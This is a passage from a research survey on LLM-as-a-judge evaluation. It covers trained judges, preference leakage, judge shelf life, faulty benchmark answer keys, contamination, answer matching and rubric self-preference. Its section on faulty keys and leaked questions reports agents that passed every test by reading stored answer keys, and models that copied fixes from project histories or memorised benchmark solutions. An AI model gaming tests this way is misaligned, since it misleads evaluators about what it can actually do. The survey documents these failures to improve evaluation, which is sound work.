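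The smallest judge (7 billion parameters) agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs when trained on 3,500 examples and on 83.7% when trained on 100,000. The largest judge (33 billion) reached 85.4% with 3,500 examples and 90.1% with 100,000. Moving from the smallest to the largest base model therefore raised agreement more than adding $4,000 worth of labels.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to remove three biases during training. To reduce position bias, they added copies of training pairs with the answers and scores swapped. In a test on the smallest judge with 3,500 examples, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed from 73.5% to 78.9%.

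What they called knowledge bias arises when the judge lacks the facts it needs, so they added reference answers to the prompts. This created a format bias, because a judge trained with one kind of prompt did poorly with the other. Randomly leaving out the references during training solved most of the problem:

| Training prompts | Agreement with GPT-4, no reference shown | Agreement with GPT-4, reference shown |
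|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| References left out at random | 76.9% | 80.4% |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where giving the judge a reference answer made it slightly worse. A reference should make judging easier, but this judge had never learned to use one.

### Shortcuts and copied mistakes

A judge model in training learns whatever predicts its labels. If the longer answer wins 70% of the training pairs, the judge can get 70% of them right by comparing lengths. Position bias is unusually easy to correct, because developers can show every pair in both orders so that position no longer predicts the winner. Style bias is harder to correct because developers can't swap the style of two answers as easily as their order.

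Huang and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with four sets of answer pairs from LLMBar in which the worse answer looks better. The four early judges scored between 17% and 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, yet they were more easily misled than GPT-4. Small models probably learn to recognize surface polish more easily than correctness.

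*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes an extreme case of judges learning a shortcut. Four judges were fine-tuned to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong, and they scored between 99.7% and 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. They had learned to find the answer from a boundary in the records, a flaw that a test set with the same boundary would not have revealed. When the researchers continued the text past that boundary, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The same added text lowered one base model's accuracy by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning.

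A judge trained on GPT-4's labels will copy GPT-4's mistakes even if it learns no shortcuts, and more GPT-4 labels would not correct them. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that a small Qwen model trained on JudgeLM's data agreed with GPT-4's labels 83.6% of the time but with human labels only 70.6% of the time. The two test sets contain different questions, so GPT-4's mistakes may explain only part of the gap.

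A student model can still be more accurate than its teacher. On a set of human labels, the largest JudgeLM agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for its teacher, GPT-4. This is possible because some of a teacher's errors are random. The student cannot predict these from the text, so it tends to copy only the systematic ones. But the comparison may overstate the student's advantage, because Huang and colleagues later measured 75.8% on the same test set for a newer version of GPT-4.

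Copying only the teacher's final scores may also be insufficient. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and treated its scores from 0 to 9 as the truth. Their judges first learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and scores. They then went through reinforcement learning, with this reward for a valid score:

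reward = 1 − (judge's score − teacher's score)² / 81

If the teacher gave an 8, a judge that gave a 6 would earn 0.95 and one that gave a 0 would earn 0.21. Liu and colleagues found that access to the teacher's reasoning was essential, so a developer who wants to copy a judge this way needs a teacher that reveals it. Reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%. But 100 steps took about 640 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for one pass of supervised fine-tuning.

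When developers use a judge's verdicts to train other models, the judge's mistakes can carry over to those models. A model trained this way can also learn to get better verdicts from the judge without actually improving.

### Losing general ability

A general-purpose model can compare answers or score them, depending on the prompt, but fine-tuning can destroy this flexibility. Huang and colleagues gave each of the four early judges the tests designed for the others. Prometheus had been trained to score single answers, and on its own test its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the labels, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose directly between two answers on JudgeLM's test, it was right only 25% of the time. Having it score each answer separately and comparing the scores raised this to 54%, still far below JudgeLM's 82%.

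The judges had also partly stopped following instructions. Auto-J's accuracy at finding factual errors in answers was 58.3% when the prompt told it to look for them and 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept using their usual output format even when told to explain their reasoning first.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. As further evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text, on the same kind of data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost the same as the smallest JudgeLM. JudgeLM's ability to write explanations evidently contributed little to its verdicts.

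These judges were small and learned from one or two kinds of prompt, so broader training may prevent the problem. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), from Salesforce, used 2.5 million training examples covering five kinds of judging, including pairwise comparison, single ratings and checking individual steps of a solution. Its 20-billion-parameter judge outperformed specialised judges with more than 70 billion. The project used a simple form of supervised fine-tuning, yet its 8-billion-parameter judge rivalled larger ones trained with reinforcement learning. The breadth and quantity of data may therefore matter as much as the training method.

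Another remedy is to use the trained judge only where it is confident. Huang and colleagues sent the less certain cases to GPT-4 and matched its accuracy for half the API fees, but this approach still depends on the larger model.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model, called a student, on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then acts as the judge, it may favour the student for resembling it. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025) with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against each other.

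To measure leakage, the study takes two students and two judges. For each student, it calculates:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The leakage score is the average excess of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average of the two rates is 50%, and 60% is 10 points above it, so the excess for GPT-4o's student is 10/50, or 20%. If there are no ties, the excess for Gemini's student is also 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

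| Two teachers who also judged | Leakage, Mistral students | Leakage, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li, Sun and colleagues call the problem widespread, but both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama could have been biased despite their near-zero scores, because the measure detects only differences between them. If both overrated the same student by the same amount, the score would not change.

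The effect was weaker when the judge and the teacher were less closely related. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the teachers themselves judged, 8.9% when the judges were closely related models, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related. The score was also only 5.2% for students trained with DPO on the teachers' preferences instead of directly on their answers. Mixing in other training data reduced the effect, but the researchers found no share of the teacher's data small enough to be clearly safe.

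The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers, since they identified them about as well as chance. Yet a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left detectable traces. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove their style reduced leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting instead reduced it to 9.8%. Leakage was greater on subjective questions than on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

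In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, the study measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student models than wrongly rejected them. Warning the judge in the prompt did not reduce this gap, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's outputs using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

Leakage makes it harder to choose a teacher for a trained judge. The strongest model usually gives the best labels, but it may also have generated training data for many of the models that the judge will grade. The judge could then pick up the teacher's biases and favour those models. Evaluators often cannot check for this overlap because developers rarely publish their training data.

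### The shelf life of a trained judge

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the models under test or the questions change after a judge is trained, in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro. Their "old" answers came from models that solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems, and their "new" answers came from models that solved 42% to 50%. The new models were mostly released later, but the release dates overlap and span less than a year, so the study measures the effect of stronger models better than the effect of time.

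Singh and colleagues trained judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both. They used GPT-4o to generate the example judgements and the answer key to determine which were right. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and a judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer with the pair shown in both orders.

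For example, a Mistral judge trained on old answers with both methods scored 71.4% on old answers and 65.2% on new ones, so its future-proofing score was −6.2 points. The same model trained on new answers scored 71.1% on new answers, a "refresh advantage" of 5.9 points over the first judge. It scored 68.5% on old answers, where the first judge scored 71.4%, so its backward compatibility was −2.9 points.

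The table shows these measures for all the judges. The maths column covers nine combinations of model and training method, and the MMLU-Pro column covers six. The new-questions row includes judges trained on either old or new answers.

| Measure | Difference in accuracy | Maths: range and average | MMLU-Pro: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Judge trained on old answers: new answers minus old | −6.2 to −0.9 (−3.6) | −1.8 to −0.1 |
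| Refresh advantage | On new answers: judge trained on new minus judge trained on old | +0.3 to +7.6 (+4.1) | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Backward compatibility | On old answers: judge trained on new minus judge trained on old | −3.3 to +2.1 (−1.1) | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Compatibility shift | Judge trained on new answers: old answers minus new | −3.4 to +1.9 (−1.6) | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| New questions | Questions not seen in training minus questions seen | −10.2 to +0.6 (−4.9) | −4.5 to −1.2 |

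Every judge trained on old answers did worse on new ones, probably because the new answers were harder to judge. Even before any judge training, the three base models scored an average of 3.5 points lower on new maths answers than on old ones, so outdated training data may not explain the drop.

The refresh advantage is better evidence that the training data matter, because it compares two judges on the same answers. The compatibility shift also supports this, since the base models did better on old answers than on new ones, but after training on new answers, most judges did better on the new ones.

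Judges' scores dropped most on new questions. Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from the training set and to questions the judges had never seen. In 17 of 18 maths comparisons, the judges did worse on the unseen questions, by as much as 10 points. The base models scored about the same on both sets, so the difference came from training. The judges had probably memorised some of the correct answers, which would help them grade any new answer to the same question. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will overestimate how well it judges answers to new ones.

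The remedy that Singh and colleagues recommend is to retrain judges on answers from current models. A retrained judge gains about four points on new maths answers and loses about one on old ones, so it can usually replace its predecessor. They also tried a cheaper approach, called continual training, in which a judge that has learned from old answers gets one further round of training on new ones. These are the results for judges trained with DPO on maths:

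| Base model and answers tested | Trained on old answers | Old answers, then new | Trained from scratch on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, new answers | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B, new answers | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B, new answers | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, old answers | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral 8B, old answers | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
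| Mistral 24B, old answers | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

In Singh and colleagues' results, judges trained from scratch are about four points more accurate on new answers than continually trained judges, for all three base models. This contradicts their claim that continual training largely removes the benefit of starting from scratch. Continual training helped Llama but barely changed the other two models. It takes about a third as many training steps, but on this evidence a developer who has the compute to retrain from scratch should do so.

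### The circularity argument

A developer needs trustworthy labels to train a judge, fresh ones to retrain it, and more to check that it works. Answer keys can supply plenty of labels for tasks such as maths, but a program can usually grade those tasks without a judge. Labels are scarcest for tasks such as judging essays or research proposals, where developers most want a judge. A developer can use another judge's verdicts as labels, but then someone has to check that judge, which also requires trustworthy labels.

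The shortage can be severe. The *TASTE* test of research proposals ended up with only 92 usable pairs, far too few to train a judge and barely enough to test one. Even the shelf-life study had to use maths and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how quickly a judge of essays becomes outdated.

Judging may be a general skill. A judge that learns to work through answers, look for mistakes and compare alternatives in maths might do the same with essays. If so, labels from tasks with checkable answers could be used to train judges for tasks without them.

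Whitehouse and colleagues applied part of this idea with 22,000 training pairs and no human labels. Of these, 5,000 were maths pairs with an answer key, like the bookstore example, and the other 17,000 came from ordinary chat requests. For each chat request, a language model wrote an altered version and answered it. That answer became the worse one in the pair because it answered a slightly different question. If the request was for a travel guide to Hawaii, the worse answer might be a good guide to Fiji.

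The resulting judges, called J1, did better than their base models on all of these tests:

| Test | Llama 8B, before and after | Llama 70B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of answers (PPE) | 54.7% → 59.2% | 65.7% → 72.9% |
| *JudgeBench*, right in both orders | 32.3% → 42.0% | 48.6% → 60.0% |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena (PPE) | 56.4% → 60.3% | 65.9% → 66.3% |
| RewardBench, a mix of chat, safety and reasoning | 69.5% → 85.7% | 85.4% → 93.3% |

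The larger judge gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human votes, even though more than three quarters of its training pairs came from chat. The smaller judge gained about 4 points on each. The RewardBench gains look better, but Whitehouse and colleagues used that test to choose which version of each judge to keep, so those gains are probably somewhat inflated.

J1 is also not a clean test of the reply, because it does not report results for a judge trained on maths alone. The gains on chat could have come entirely from the chat pairs. Those pairs teach a judge to notice when an answer does not fit the request, but not which of two relevant travel guides is better.

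Other evidence on whether the skill carries over is mixed. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models whose scores on a benchmark focused on correctness ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. On everyday subjective requests, they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, so being much better at recognising correct answers brought little advantage. The paper suggests that people's preferences split roughly 70 to 30. If so, no judge that gives everyone the same verdict could score much above 70%, and the result would be weak evidence about transfer. The same limit may explain why the larger J1 barely improved on human votes.

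*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for objective quality. Models that only output a score picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, while those trained to reason first picked it 81.8% of the time. This supports the idea that reasoning helps with subjective judgements too. But general-purpose reasoning models did no better than models trained specifically for judging, and individual models' accuracy ranged from 18% to 92% depending on the genre, which suggests that the skill does not transfer fully.

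*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggests that training may transfer better from chat to maths than from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones, though its experiments trained models to write answers, not to judge them. Training with a program that checked answers produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts the researchers used. Training on chat with a reward model improved open-ended answers more, and it improved maths almost as much as training on maths did.

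Some of the progress in training judges also comes from making more of their work checkable. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to write and run code while assessing an answer. These judges outperformed strong reasoning judges by up to 7.7 points in pairwise judging, and one version learned without examples from a teacher model. Running code helps much less with judging a poem than with checking a sum or a program.

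The reply is therefore strongest for tasks like the training tasks, such as new maths problems or long technical answers with errors to find. The evidence does not yet show that labels from checkable tasks are enough for questions of taste.

The circularity argument is weaker for checking a judge than for training one, because checking takes far fewer labels. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of a random sample of 400 answers, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. At $2.50 to $3.75 each, the labels would cost $1,000 to $1,500. A developer could train a judge on cheap labels from maths and then buy enough human labels to test whether it also works on travel guides. The developer would have to repeat the check as new models appeared, and it would be of little use on tasks where experts disagree with each other.

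## Faulty answer keys, and judges that are given a key or a rubric

Developers who train or check a judge with an answer key assume that the key is right. If the key is faulty, a program will still apply it consistently, producing a score that looks precise and repeats perfectly but is wrong. Faulty keys distort the best models' scores most, because these models have already solved most of the sound questions, and many of the questions they still fail may be faulty.

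### Wrong keys

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions. Fifteen of the 40 answers (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning.

That rate applies to model-written answers that nobody had checked, but a correct human label can also become corrupted. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes software that repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to raise the model's score on contract reviews. The program that loaded the human reviewers' decisions had reversed some of them. The software deleted correct compliance rules from the prompt because deleting them made the model agree with a reversed label.

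The effect of wrong keys on a score is easy to calculate. Let w be the share of questions with wrong keys, p the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the probability that it gives the answer a wrong key demands:

score = (1 − w) × p + w × m

If 5% of the keys are wrong and no model's answers match them, models with accuracies of 94% and 90% score 89.3% and 85.5%. Both scores are too low, but the models are still ranked correctly. Wrong keys can reverse the ranking only if some models match them more often than others.

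### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different but equally good fix may fail them.

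OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it released the benchmark in August 2024. Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version, with three people checking each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one:

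| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail of the code that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task, the model had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another task, the description covered one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

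The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, and the share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, and faulty tests could account for many of them.

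OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

Some of those tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound. By that count, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

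METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found that four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected many fixes that had passed the tests. A maintainer can reject working code because of its style, so these rejections do not measure how often the code was wrong.

Parsers can reward failures as well as reject correct answers. An early version of Wahi's system replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then replied without any ratings, and the parser silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s were closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

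### Questions seen in training

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework the task came from, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points that added to their scores.

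Leaked answers do more damage when the tests are also faulty, because memorizing the original fix may be the only way to pass a faulty test. Suppose 16.4% of the tasks are faulty. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 75.2%. Model B solves 85% of the sound tasks but has memorized enough fixes to pass 40% of the faulty ones, so it scores 77.6% and ranks first.

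Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. In one of Wahi's systems, agents passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true pass rate was 68%.

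### Tasks with no single right answer

No answer key can list every good travel guide to Hawaii, and even short factual questions often have several right answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, removed the options from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and kept only the questions specific enough to have a single correct answer. This filtering removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share from science and technical subjects.

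Multiple choice avoids the problem by listing the permitted answers, but the options can reveal which answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. Models do not necessarily use such clues in a normal test. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

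A model answer is also a poor substitute for a key when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

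### How far each fault can be repaired

A wrong answer key is usually easier to correct than a biased judge. Once someone corrects the key, a program can rescore every stored answer, and the correction applies equally to all models. A judge's errors can differ depending on the model being graded, so evaluators have to measure them again for each new model.

Finding the faults is harder. Three engineers originally checked each SWE-bench Verified task, but they missed at least 82 faulty tasks, and the benchmark was in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. That audit took at least 828 reviews. It started from tasks that a model had failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too weak.

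An engineer can prove that a test is faulty by writing code that meets the description and fails the test, but it is rarely possible to prove that a single verdict from a judge is biased.

AI models are making it cheaper to audit answer keys. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced a benchmark auditing initiative (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

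Leaked questions are the hardest of these faults to repair, because nobody can remove them from a trained model. Evaluators can keep questions private or replace them regularly, as LiveBench does. To prevent copying during a test, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's later history before the model starts work. Wahi adds questions that a model could not answer legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

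Like judge bias, contamination helps some models more than others and is hard to detect by reading the questions. Switching to a judge does not remove contamination, since models can also train on leaked prompts and rubrics. But when a task has many good answers, correcting the key won't help, and evaluators need a judge or a narrower question.

### Matching an answer to a known one

Evaluators can avoid some of these faults by combining an answer key with a judge. In answer matching, the evaluator asks a question without multiple-choice options, and the model replies in its own words. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decides whether the reply means the same thing as the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam uses this method to grade answers.

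Chandak and colleagues compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can establish whether each answer is correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance in much the same way as Cohen's κ. These are the results for answers from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Grading method | Agreement with the ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
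| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Without the correct answer, DeepSeek V3 graded much less accurately than the small Qwen matcher, even though it has about 400 times as many parameters. The table also shows that an average can look good even when individual verdicts are wrong. Marking each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43.

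A program can grade MATH, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions. Recent matchers, which are given the correct answer, agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without the correct answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Answer matching also changed the rankings of several models and lowered their scores. The best model scored 60% on the GPQA-Diamond questions that had a single correct answer. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they were given options. The researchers found no sign of self-preference in the three matchers they compared, but they did not test whether a model could fool a matcher with a vague reply or a list of answers.

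Matching is the wrong method when a question has many correct answers that are easy to check directly. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simpler than deciding whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference.

### Long answers, and references that are wrong

A judge that grades long answers against a reference has to follow the reasoning as well as compare results. To test this, Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. They added the 40 MT-Bench questions, with the faulty references corrected. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear human verdict.

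Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one that a person had written. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts (Cohen's κ) for three of the judges when they marked one answer at a time:

| Judge | Judge answered the question correctly | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
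| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges did only slightly better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A correct reference removed most of this weakness, because the judges no longer had to solve the problem themselves. Even the small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with people more than GPT-4o did without one.

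Krumdick and colleagues also edited the human references so that they looked similar but reached a wrong result. These are the average κ values for the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference shown to the judge | κ |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
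| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference did far more harm than no reference, while an irrelevant one did no harm. Given a wrong reference, judges mostly marked correct answers as wrong, as a program with a wrong answer key would. In a few cases, a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference.

Letting a judge overrule the reference answer helps when the reference is wrong, but it also lets the judge reject a correct one. Evaluators could forbid overruling, as Humanity's Last Exam does, and still have the judge flag any reference that appears wrong so that a person can check it.

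The second row of the table suggests that people could save money by checking a model-written answer instead of writing one themselves. But the judge's self-preference increased when it used its own unchecked answer as the reference.

### Showing the judge the source

When an answer is based on a document, the judge needs the document more than a reference answer. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that they did not give a cost. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts, but when it also saw the passages, it found a price range in one of them.

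Access to the source affected judges' accuracy more than the choice of judge did. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy on a set of labelled claims, which is the average of the share of errors a judge catches and the share of correct claims it accepts. Guessing would score 0.5. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least 10, scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. In a related test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

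### Rubrics

The criteria in a rubric can carry different numbers of points, and some take points away. For a travel guide to Hawaii, a rubric might give 5 points for covering at least two islands and 3 for including typical prices, and take away 4 for recommending an attraction that has closed. A guide that does all three gets 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points out of a possible 8. A reader can see why the guide lost points, but a rubric can be as faulty as an answer key. If it has no criterion for style, for example, a dull guide could still get full marks.

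Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges still favour their own answers when the criteria are objective. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark whose rules a program can check, and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They turned each instruction and each of 5,685 tests into a criterion, and had twelve models judge one another's answers and their own without running any code.

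Their measure of self-preference is a ratio:

ratio = share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly passes in its own answers / the same share in answers from unrelated models

If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the failed tests in its own programs and 3% in other models' programs, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Ratio on instructions | Ratio on programs | Verdicts on programs that were correct |
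|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 65% |

On instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, so the evidence that self-preference persists under objective criteria comes mainly from the programs. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, so its ratio of 20 on the programs does not mean that most of its verdicts were wrong. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely marked failed tests as passed in other models' programs.

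Whether a program passes a test is objective, but it can be hard to predict by reading the program, as these judges had to do. GPT-5 may also have repeated its own misunderstandings of the problems. Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were for all twelve judges, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. General difficulty therefore can't be the full explanation, but misunderstandings that only GPT-5 has could still be part of it.

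On HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general strictness would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Scores were compared with a majority vote of five other judges, so the comparison does not establish which scores were medically right. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that deduct points and on subjects such as communication and emergency referrals.

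Rubrics still led to less self-preference than pairwise judging, though not less than single ratings. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced it further but did not remove it. Dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed also helped. When a program can check a criterion, such as a word limit, the simplest solution is to use the program instead of a judge.

### Judges that run code or inspect files

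You and colleagues describe judging with tools as a loop. The judge chooses a check, runs it, records the result, and then chooses another check or gives its verdict. Some judges follow a fixed list of checks, while others decide what to check next based on what they have found.

GPT-5 would not have had to predict the test results if it could have run the tests on its own programs. A judge of a travel guide could look up whether a museum is open, but it could not find out by searching whether the guide is enjoyable to read.

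OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a useful test of such judges because agents and engineers reviewed the same tasks. The agents could open the project's files, run its tests and study failed attempts. Their review, in which a researcher made the final decisions, marked 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers marked 249, though the two lists may not fully overlap. The largest difference was in tests that were too weak, which the agents' review found in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers found in 9.4%. One possible reason is that a missing test produces no error message to investigate, unlike a test that wrongly rejects good code.

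Tools do not improve every kind of judging. You et al. tested five judges that run their own checks, using three benchmarks based largely on preferences, and the gains were uneven. A false hint can also lead a judge to ignore its tools' results. Wahi's safeguard is to let a failed mechanical check overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse. This works only if the check is sound, and the test that required the name "get_annotation" would still reject working code under that rule.

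### Which method suits which task

The table starts with tasks that need no judge and ends with those that depend on one most.

| Task | Suitable scoring method | What the judge must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a numerical answer | Program that compares the answer with a verified key | Nothing |
| Code with a clear specification | Audited tests | Nothing for whether it works; assess readability if that matters |
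| Short factual question with one correct answer | Answer matching | Recognise different wordings of the same answer |
| Long worked solution | Reference-guided judging with a verified reference | Follow the reasoning and accept other valid methods |
| Summary, or answer based on documents | Judge that sees the source | Find the relevant passage and compare each claim with it |
| Medical advice or a professional report | Expert rubric, with judges from several model families | Interpret each criterion without favouring its own answers |
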